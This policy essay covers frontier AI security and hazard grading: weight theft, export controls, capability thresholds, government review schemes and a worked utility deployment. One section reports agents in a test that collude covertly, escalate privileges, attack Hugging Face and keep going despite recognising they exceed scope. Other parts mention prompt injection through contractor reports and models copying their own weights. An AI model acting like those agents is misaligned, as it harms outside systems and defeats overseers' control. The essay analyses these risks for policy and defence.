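In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to bring frontier AI under tighter control because the security risks are real, but he warns that this could leave it in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. He still wants security measures, but ones that distribute some power as well as concentrating it.

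Most of the SL5 controls protect a file, so they don't by themselves require secrecy about how a model behaves. An independent evaluator can query a model through a restricted interface without being able to copy it. For a deeper examination, the evaluator could work inside the developer's secure facility. Daily Sabah reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. Any evaluator might leak something, but a few vetted outsiders add little to the risk at a company where hundreds of employees already have similar access. Arnold's proposal to classify the methods themselves is harder to reconcile with outside scrutiny. Arnold has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but still thinks transparency alone cannot keep out foreign spies.

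### Screening people by nationality

Ding is a Chinese citizen, and some people would conclude that AI companies should stop hiring Chinese citizens for sensitive work. Arnold doesn't call for this, but the clearances he proposes could have a similar effect, because the US government normally grants them only to its own citizens.

The loss of talent would be large. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022 about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Many would presumably take their knowledge to competitors, some of them in China. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, argues that some interaction between American and Chinese researchers is best for AI, though he also favours limits on China's acquisition of technology that threatens US security.

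AI companies can screen employees and still recruit from around the world if they base the screening on conduct and access. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended both attracting AI talent globally and raising security requirements for AI companies. Nevo cites the US nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent for background checks on private-sector employees. In Ding's case, the most useful warnings would have been a year of uploads to a private account, an undisclosed second job and the use of his badge to enter the building when he wasn't there. A security team could have looked for all of these without considering his citizenship.

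### Export controls on weights

US export law can treat weights as a controlled technology that a developer may not send abroad without a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced the first such control. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and exempted openly published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

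The government returned to the idea abruptly in 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. They stayed off for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

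This was a strange use of a rule for keeping technology secret. A customer who queries a hosted model receives an answer but never the weights, and the Commerce Department had traditionally not counted using software over the internet as exporting it. The order might have made distillation harder while it lasted, but it also cut off American hospitals and banks. The outage was far longer than those caused by technical faults in 2024 and 2025, which lasted hours.

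By October the administration had a broader framework for AI models but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, in which outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign bank that relies on an American model therefore has to plan for losing access on short notice, under a rule it may not be able to read.

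Export controls can stop a law-abiding developer from selling weights to a foreign buyer, or from placing copies in countries where they would be easier to steal. They can also add to the penalties for a thief who is caught. They do little against an intelligence service, which would steal the weights rather than apply for a licence. They also can't recover weights that a developer has published, as Khawam points out, although he thinks controls can still reduce the risks at other points. For closed models, protection against theft depends mainly on the developer's own security.

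## Frontier AI as a hazard graded by capability

The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June depended on the nationality of their users. Under a hazard classification, a model that can break into well-defended computers would get the same grade whether a bank, an intelligence agency or a student used it, and that grade would determine which safeguards it needs. An ordinary vulnerability score, by contrast, rates a single flaw, and RAND's security levels rate a developer's security by the attackers it could stop.

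Most schemes express the grade as a capability threshold, meaning an ability that would make serious harm much easier to cause. The usual measure is "uplift", the difference the model makes compared with search engines, textbooks and older models. Suppose a small group with some training in biology has a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous pathogen unaided and a 4 per cent chance with a model's help. If 50 such groups tried, the expected number of successes would be

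without the model: 50 × 0.01 = 0.5

with the model: 50 × 0.04 = 2

The model would raise the share of groups that succeed from 1 per cent to 4 per cent, quadrupling the expected number of successes even though 96 per cent of groups would still fail. Nobody can measure such percentages directly, because the experiment would involve making a real weapon. Evaluators rely on substitutes, such as written questions, harmless laboratory tasks and expert judgement, and then have to decide whether the uplift is "significant".

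### Developers' own thresholds

Developers wrote the first schemes for grading a model's hazard by its capabilities. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares the policies of 12 companies. It finds that each company names the abilities that would pose a severe risk, then says how it will protect the weights and restrict the use of a model that has them.

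These policies deal with large-scale risks to public safety and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system. The policies leave out most harms, so a model could do a lot of damage by giving bad legal advice without getting a higher grade.

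OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two grades, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is High for cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, because it could do harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

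GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the top grade, Critical. The Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical cyber abilities, and paused internal uses of it that did not meet stricter security standards. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began a limited release, reserving the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The top grade therefore led to tighter access rather than a ban. OpenAI itself had defined the grade, applied it, chosen the safeguards and judged them sufficient.

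Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds depend even more on wording. Its 2025 policy used "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The lower of its two weapons thresholds covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the matching safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed that threshold. It has since rewritten the policy, and its CB-2 threshold now concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. The two statements are compatible, since a model can help a capable group considerably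 without enabling a new kind of weapon. But a different evaluator could conclude from the same evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2.

These schemes have constrained developers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, and the company has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. A company that wanted only good publicity would probably have released it. But OpenAI can change its own rules, and the 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so one careless company could lower the standard for others.

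The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the strongest developers lacked independent oversight. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate in a letter that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, federal agencies grade models themselves. They measure a model's cyber abilities against a secret benchmark, and a model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks developers to let it examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Developers can refuse, and the order expressly states that it does not create a power to license models.

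CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that it took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". Neither OpenAI nor the government has to disclose whether Astra got the label, so the public can see only OpenAI's own grade for that model.

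Companies have had unequal access to the rules. The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A developer that knows roughly what the benchmark tests can prepare for it in a way that a smaller rival can't.

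Semafor also cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper software. If so, the scheme does not grade models purely by capability. A Chinese model with the same cyber abilities would be just as dangerous to an American bank, but agencies would have to obtain it and test it without its maker's help.

The government's capacity to test is also in doubt. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which published the critical evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear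 political influence over the findings, though others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

### A public hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* began circulating on 17 November 2026 without a named author. It proposes that NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents.

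The proposal would also station federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check that safeguards fit each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions. Companies that knowingly conceal serious risks could face civil penalties. The document compares the examiners to Pentagon staff who monitor production inside weapons factories rather than waiting for a weapon to misfire.

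| Scheme | What it measures | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' thresholds | Abilities the developer considers catastrophic, mostly in biology, chemistry and cyber operations | The developer | Safeguards, restricted access or a delayed release, under rules the developer can change |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Cyber abilities, on a secret benchmark | Federal agencies | The "covered frontier model" label and a request for early access, which the developer can refuse |
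| Proposed hazard scale | Abilities relevant to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control | Federal agencies, using published levels | Compulsory safeguards, which resident examiners check |

One alternative to the hazard scale is Senator Maria Cantwell's plan, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, under which NIST would write standards and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release. Democrats will have a new opportunity to pass something similar when they take control of Congress in January. But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that this will be difficult, partly because President Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. The accord he signed with AI executives in September is voluntary.

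### Europe's security duties

The European Union already ties legal duties to a model's grade. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. The duties themselves are binding, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

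The code's security chapter treats protection from theft as part of controlling a hazard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), signatories promise in Measure 5.1 to keep systemic risks acceptable throughout a model's life, and in Commitment 6 to secure the model and its infrastructure over the same period. They must specify which kinds of attacker their defences should withstand, including outsiders and insiders, and choose measures to match. The code lifts Commitment 6 for a model less capable than one anyone can already download. This is sensible because open models catch up quickly, but "less capable" is hard to judge when one model is better at biology and another at hacking.

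The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report. A signatory has two days to report that its model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code expressly counts a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control as such a breach. In November, a panel advising California's governor proposed shortening the state's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

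### Plutonium, pathogens and models

Comparisons between AI and nuclear power have become common in American politics. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, wants a federal agency for AI like those for nuclear power and aircraft, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). How well the comparison works depends on which feature of nuclear regulation one wants to borrow.

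The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold. Under its 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a building in Category 3, where an accident could do significant harm nearby. At 900 grams the building moved to Category 2, where the harm could spread across the site. (The department has since revised the figures.) Category 1 is for facilities such as large reactors, whose accidents could harm people beyond the fence. For a mixture, inspectors divide each quantity by its own threshold and add the results. A building with 5 grams of plutonium and half the threshold amount of another material scores

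5 / 8.4 + 0.5 ≈ 1.1

which is above 1 and puts it in Category 3. Two inspectors with the same measurements will get the same answer. No one can weigh a model's ability to help a terrorist, so an AI scale would imitate the categories without the measurement that makes them easy to apply.

Biosafety levels are a closer parallel because they depend on judgement. The four levels run from harmless bacteria to viruses such as Ebola, and the choice depends on how an organism spreads, how ill it makes people, whether a treatment exists and what work is being done. A laboratory can test ordinary blood samples that contain HIV at level 2, but needs stricter precautions to grow the virus in large quantities. A model might similarly need a higher level as an agent with internet access than as a chatbot. The US biosafety manual is only guidance. Much of its force comes from funding conditions, and separate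 laws govern the most dangerous organisms. A published AI scale would also need a law to make its safeguards enforceable.

Graded safeguards and inspection can both be applied well to frontier AI. A spelling checker needs less protection than a model that can attack power stations. A resident examiner at an AI developer could spot a missing safeguard before a model is released, as resident inspectors can at nuclear plants.

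Containment works less well for model weights than for physical materials such as plutonium. Removing a gram of plutonium leaves the store a gram lighter, and a detector may pick up the missing material's radiation. Copying weights leaves the originals in place and emits no radiation to detect, and some developers publish their weights. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that developers of closed models can combine several layers of protection, while open-weight models are hard to safeguard at all. A scale that required monitoring of users at some level would in practice forbid publishing the weights of any model at that level. The November proposal doesn't mention open weights, so it doesn't address this consequence, which is its most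 contentious.

The same skill also serves defenders. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, told The Irish Times that information for making a bioweapon is also used to create "an antidote or a vaccine". Pathogens have defensive uses too, and high-security laboratories exist partly to develop vaccines. Only a few dozen laboratories need to handle live Ebola, but thousands of banks, hospitals and software companies could use a model that finds flaws in their own systems. Denying them the model would leave those flaws open to the next attacker with a similar one.

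OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind try to solve this by vetting people who want access to advanced abilities. This is probably the best available compromise, but somebody still has to decide who may use a model once it is dangerous enough, a decision that a hazard classification was supposed to avoid. A small software firm in Nairobi may find it harder to get approval than a large bank in New York.

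### How good are the measurements?

A test stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, which researchers call saturation. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated all its current cyber evaluations. Failing an easy test is decent evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but when a model gets full marks, the evaluator can't tell how far its ability exceeds the test. The developer must then write harder tests, which takes time, or assume that the model is dangerous. OpenAI took the second, more cautious course in its first statement about Astra, as did Anthropic in its decision on Opus 4.

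Good scores on a new test still wouldn't establish how a model behaves elsewhere. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says it is very difficult to learn much about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, calls the situation "a mess" and adds that results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together.

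Outside evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure" to keep developers willing to work with them, as quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The governor's panel suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Assigning auditors would prevent developers from choosing lenient ones, but auditors would still need the developers' cooperation to run deep tests.

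Some lawmakers would avoid these difficulties by counting the calculations that went into training. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would compel developers to submit any model above 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release. A developer can calculate that number before training starts, and can't easily argue about it. But computing is only a proxy for danger, and it gets worse with time. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years bring three halvings:

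10²⁶ × (1/2)³ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵

A developer could then match the capability of today's borderline model with an eighth of the computing, and the bill would not cover the new model. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but only Congress could adopt it. It would be better to use the computing threshold to choose which models to test, and to grade them on the results.

Secret criteria make it harder for a developer to train its model to do well or badly on the tests. Semafor adds that early knowledge of a model's offensive abilities could have strategic value for the government, which would want to keep it private anyway. These are reasons to hide the test questions, but they don't justify hiding the threshold, which models crossed it or the safeguards that should follow. Agencies could publish those and keep the questions secret, much as schools publish a syllabus but not the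 exam. At present a hospital can't use the federal grade in its own decisions because it doesn't know which models have one.

### Voluntary review as licensing

The text of the June order contradicts Conner's claim in Lawfare, a legal publication, that the scheme is de facto licensing. There is no public evidence that the government has used the framework to block a release, and OpenAI released Astra after submitting it.

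The label "de facto licensing" fits the order combined with other government powers much better than it fits the order alone. The Commerce Department made its export demand to Anthropic ten days after President Trump signed the order. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu described the demand as an awkward use of an export law to hold back models because of their hacking abilities. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its main products for more than two weeks may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

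Hatheway (2026) made the opposite criticism in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, published in May while the White House was still considering the order, arguing that reviewing a model "without consequence" would not be meaningful oversight. Both critics may be right. The scheme gives the public little assurance because it states no consequence for a dangerous model, but the government has enough informal power to make companies nervous about refusing.

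An open licensing law could protect developers better than this, because it would normally have published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill with strict limits on the power to block a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could act only on a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such limits after its treatment in 2026. They may be too tight for an emergency that unfolds in hours, but everyone would know what the government may do and why.

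### A system that exceeds its authority

Most of these schemes grew out of worries about people misusing models, but in July 2026 the danger came from the AI systems themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cyber test in isolation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

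Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI said the AI had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", as quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The Center for AI Safety says the agents were trying to steal the test answers, while METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. On either account, the goal was trivial compared with what the agents did to reach it. Their recorded reasoning suggests that some recognised they were exceeding the test's intended scope, and they continued.

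OpenAI had received a warning on 4 July, when agents that had gained administrative privileges made a change that caused an outage on one of its internal systems. The company withdrew the privileges, patched the system, removed the agents' first message board and continued training. This response roughly followed the ordinary vulnerability cycle, and it fixed the particular weakness but not the agents' tendency to look for another way. Within days they had built a second board.

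Software security rules generally assume that a program does what its operator wants unless it has a bug or an attacker has taken it over. Threat models list outsiders, dishonest employees and untrusted suppliers. In July, the threat came from the product being tested. The nearest familiar category is an insider threat, since the agents began with legitimate access to some systems. But prison does not deter an agent, and few companies have to plan for 700 insiders acting together.

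The infrastructure view is even less suited to the problem, because it treats an outage as the harm to prevent. At Hugging Face, the harm occurred because the agents kept running, and the remedy was to stop them. California's panel wants developers to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency, and wants state officials to be able to order a shutdown if a company refuses. If hospitals and banks come to depend on a model, shutting it down will disrupt them, and officials may hesitate to order a shutdown when one is needed.

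After the July incident, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for training and testing, and it now monitors its frontier models in all internal uses that involve tools. It also says it should not rely on isolated test environments alone. In November California's attorney general sued the company over cyberattacks by its agents. The wider damage was limited, and Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents leading developers have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in losses or widespread deaths. The July incident was therefore a near miss by the standard in Anthropic's draft bill, and near misses are the best evidence available for setting hazard levels. A proposed scale has the wrong levels if it would have given those agents a low grade in June, before the incident.

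A capability grade alone would still not have predicted the July attack, because the outcome also depended on what the agents tended to do and how well OpenAI had contained them. Two models with equal hacking skill could need different safeguards if only one reliably stays within its instructions. Evaluators measure that reliability less accurately than they measure skill, since an agent may behave well on a hundred tests and badly on the first task where cheating would help. Until those measurements improve, it is safer to set safeguards by ability and to treat good behaviour in tests as weak grounds for relaxing them.

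Timing is the other weakness, because the June order asks for access in the last 30 days before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so a review at that stage would have come too late. On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so the first grade would have to be a forecast based on the planned computing and the previous model's abilities. The developer would then need to test the model during training and tighten its safeguards if the forecast proved too low.

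## One deployment assessed under each classification

Even an accurate hazard grade leaves most decisions to the customer, because it describes the model, not the job the customer gives it. Suppose an American electricity company uses a hosted frontier model as an agent. The agent reads maintenance records, including sensor histories, engineers' notes and reports from outside contractors. It then drafts changes to the software that controls equipment such as transformers and switches.

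A contractor might report that a transformer is running hot. The agent finds similar reports from other substations and drafts a change that starts the cooling fans at 60°C instead of 70°C. The agent can't load anything itself. An engineer reads the draft, tries it on a test rig and loads it.

The company is invented, but real guidance covers cases like it. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), security agencies from seven countries advise owners of critical infrastructure on using AI near the computers that control physical equipment. They expect companies to use language models mainly on business networks, with data copied out of the control network. They also warn that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A draft that an engineer must approve isn't a safety decision, but it would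 become one in practice if the engineer stopped reading drafts carefully.

Energy Central, an industry site, points out that almost all of the grid's mandatory security standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it.

### Six assessments

Each row of this table assesses the agent as if one classification were the only one that mattered.

| Classification | Attacker assumed | Worst outcome | First three controls | Who bears the cost | Who must be told of an incident |
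|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | An outsider who hides instructions in a contractor's report | An engineer loads a harmful change | Read-only access to records; an engineer's approval; a test rig | The electricity company | The developer, if the contract says so; CISA for a substantial incident, once its rule takes effect |
| Critical infrastructure | A saboteur, or nobody if the cause is a faulty update | Many utilities make the same bad change, and a region loses power | Practice in working without the model; a tested substitute; gradual updates | The company, and its customers through their bills | CISA, as above; the Department of Energy and the grid's information-sharing centre for some events |
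| Intelligence exposure | A foreign intelligence service, or an insider at the developer | A foreign state learns where the grid is weakest | Removal of site names and diagrams; short retention; narrow search permissions | The company, partly through a less useful agent | Often nobody outside the company, if no one broke in |
| Supplier risk | The developer, or a government that can give it orders | The developer withdraws the model or alters it to cause harm | Checks on ownership; notice of changes; a replacement supplier | The company | Federal customers, if their contracts exclude the product |
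| Theft target | A state that wants the model weights | The state runs the model without safeguards | Isolated weights; limits on outgoing traffic; staff vetting | The developer, then its customers through prices | Regulators in some places; the company only if its contract says so |
| Hazard | An account holder with bad intentions, or the agent itself | The agent attacks other computers, including those that run the grid | Capability tests; misuse monitoring; a way to stop the agent | Mostly the developer | Regulators in some places, if the harm is serious enough |

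The last column will soon change. A pending federal rule would give companies 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, probably from early 2027 (National Law Review, *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026). The proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, but its duties do not bind anyone until the final version takes effect (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). CISA missed its September target for publishing the final rule and sent it for White House review on 1 October. Listed companies must already disclose certain incidents to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four days (Mondaq, *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*).

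The new rule would still miss an event that other utilities would want to know about. Suppose the engineer notices that a draft change would disable a transformer's overheating alarm, and traces the change to a hidden sentence in a contractor's report. The grid is unaffected, so the company could reasonably decide it has no substantial incident to report. But the same contractor may work for ten other utilities that use the same model. The company should warn them and the developer anyway, and it will do so faster if its plan already names the person responsible for the warning.

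### Where the answers agree

Five of the six assessments support keeping the agent off the control network. The separation limits the harm that a planted instruction, a hostile supplier or a misbehaving agent can do. It also keeps a model outage from stopping equipment and lets the company choose which data leave. CISA recommends a "push-based" design for this purpose, in which the control network sends data out and the AI system has no lasting route back in. The theft assessment gives no reason for the separation, because the company never holds the weights.

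The company must also be able to work without the model in most of these cases. The developer might suffer an outage, get into a dispute with the government, or shut the service down to contain a thief or a dangerous agent. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so a written fallback plan is not enough. Engineers should probably draft some changes by hand every month.

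An engineer's approval and a test rig are also useful under several classifications, provided they fail independently. Suppose the agent drafts 500 changes a year, 2 of them harmful, and that the engineer misses 10 per cent of harmful drafts and the rig 20 per cent.

independent checks: 2 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.04 harmful changes a year

engineer approves whatever the rig passes: 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 harmful changes a year

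That is the difference between one bad change every 25 years and one every two and a half. Ee and colleagues draw the same lesson from the Fukushima nuclear accident, where a tsunami disabled emergency generators and several backup batteries at the same time. To keep the checks separate, the company could have the engineer record a decision before seeing the rig's result.

### Copies of the model

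The assessments conflict over how many sites should hold the model, because extra copies make an outage less likely and a theft more likely.

Let *p* be the chance that a thief copies the weights from a given site during a year, and *q* the chance that a given site is down when the company urgently needs it. With *n* sites:

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance of a total outage = qⁿ

The table uses invented values of 1 per cent for *p* and 5 per cent for *q*. Its last column adds a 0.5 per cent chance that one fault, such as a bad update, disables every site at once.

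| Sites | Theft | Total outage, independent failures | Total outage, with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

If sites fail independently, going from one site to three roughly triples the chance of theft and makes a total outage 400 times less likely. This assumes that all sites are equally well guarded and equally reliable, that any one of them can carry the whole load, and that theft from one site does as much damage as theft from all three.

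A shared fault greatly weakens the case for the third site. Going from two sites to three then raises the chance of theft by about one percentage point and lowers the chance of an outage by only a quarter of a point. A fourth site adds almost another point of theft risk for practically no benefit. Money spent on releasing updates gradually would help more, because it reduces the shared fault.

Thefts can also have a shared cause. If one stolen administrator's password opens every site, the chance of theft stays near 1 per cent however many sites hold a copy. But a developer in a hurry might rent a third site with weaker guards. If the chance of theft there were 3 per cent, the overall chance of theft would be about 4.9 per cent.

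The right number of sites also depends on how much harm a theft or an outage would do. With independent failures and one urgent need a year, three sites are better than one only if a theft does less than about 2.5 times as much harm as an outage. For this company, an outage means engineers draft changes by hand for a while, whereas a theft could do billions of dollars of damage to other people. However, some of the developer's many other customers may be much less able to wait.

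The electricity company can avoid part of the conflict by keeping an openly published model on its own computers as a substitute. Anyone can already download that model's weights, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing the company's copy. The substitute may write worse drafts, but it doesn't depend on the developer's servers or updates. The company has to test the substitute before it is needed.

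### Misuse monitoring and grid secrets

Long logs help the developer catch misuse, but this company's logs would include maintenance records that show which transformers are old, which alarms are faulty and how long repairs take. CISA advises companies to log AI systems' inputs and outputs for later analysis, and to avoid sharing sensitive data with externally hosted AI models.

Suppose the agent sends 400 records a day. An intruder could find 12,000 records at once if the developer keeps them for 30 days, but only 800 if it keeps them for two days. With two-day retention, however, the developer's servers would never hold more than two days of evidence of an attack spread over three weeks in small steps that each look innocent.

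The developer could instead screen each request as it arrives and store only the suspicious ones, while the company keeps the complete log. That log would be valuable to a spy, and a dishonest employee might try to edit it, so the company would need to store it where the agent's users can't change it. The company would also detect somewhat less, because it sees only its own requests. It couldn't link suspicious accounts across thousands of customers the way Anthropic did with the distillation campaigns.

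CISA singles out network diagrams, equipment lists and descriptions of safety systems for extra protection because they stay useful to an attacker for a long time. The agent can probably do without most diagrams, but it needs to know when two faults occurred at the same substation. The company could therefore replace each substation's name with a code and keep the key to itself. A determined analyst might still recognise a large substation from its equipment, which is a reason to keep retention short even after removing the names.

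### Fast updates and slow approval

Under the software classification, the company would install a security fix quickly. Under the infrastructure and supplier classifications, it would test the new version first, since an update can break the agent or contain something harmful. CISA recommends both updating regularly and doing enough testing on separate equipment before an AI system goes into use.

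Imagine that the developer announces a new version that resists a known kind of prompt injection. The company's engineers need 30 days to test it. If the chance that someone exploits the old weakness is 0.1 per cent a day, the delay carries a risk of

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3 per cent

If 2 per cent of new versions have a serious fault that the tests would catch, immediate installation looks slightly safer, assuming the two failures would do equal harm. But both numbers are guesses, and a small change in either would reverse the answer.

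A better choice is to restrict the agent during the test. The company can stop it from reading contractors' reports, which is the route an outsider would use, and let it continue with sensor histories and its own engineers' notes. The agent loses a month of useful information, but the restriction removes most of the 3 per cent risk. Changing a permission also takes only minutes, much less time than approving a new model.

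With a hosted model, the developer may have full control over when updates happen. The contract should let the company stay on the old version for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, and specify who decides when a fix can't wait. If the developer discovers that the old version is dangerous, the hazard assessment has to take precedence over the 60 days, and the engineers go back to drafting by hand.

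### Defenders and containment

The company's security team wants to use the most capable model available to search its control software for flaws, but a hazard classification would restrict that model.

Ee and colleagues faced a similar conflict when they proposed databases of attacks on and with AI models. Defenders need such information, but attackers can learn from it too. They suggested restricting it to selected organisations, for example through the Frontier Model Forum. This would help AI developers, but the electricity company, which has the vulnerable equipment, doesn't belong to the forum. Their other suggestion was to follow the software industry's practice of reporting flaws privately before disclosing them publicly.

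The company can apply both ideas by separating two uses. The maintenance agent runs on the ordinary version of the model, which refuses requests for advanced attacks. A few vetted security staff use a separate account with fuller abilities on a copy of the control software disconnected from the grid. They report what they find to the equipment maker first. A rural cooperative with two computer staff might not pass the developer's vetting, so a larger utility or a government agency might have to run the search for it.

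### What one overall rating hides

Suppose the company borrows the US government's method and rates each part and use for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The ratings might look like this. The last column shows the remaining risk that the company decides to accept.

| Part or use | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance records sent to the model | High | Moderate | Low | The developer may miss misuse that develops over weeks |
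| Drafting changes to control software | Moderate | High | Low | The agent lacks contractors' reports while engineers test an update |
| Summarising records for the budget | Moderate | Low | Low | Some summaries will contain mistakes |
| Model weights, which the developer holds | High | High | Low | The company cannot inspect the developer's defences |

Under the highest-rating rule, the whole system is rated "high", although nothing in it rates high for availability. A security officer who sees only the overall rating may start from the strictest requirements for backup sites and rapid recovery, and press the developer to keep more copies of the model. The developer would then raise the chance of theft to prevent an outage it could easily tolerate. The officer can remove unnecessary controls later, but the overall rating doesn't show which ones to remove.

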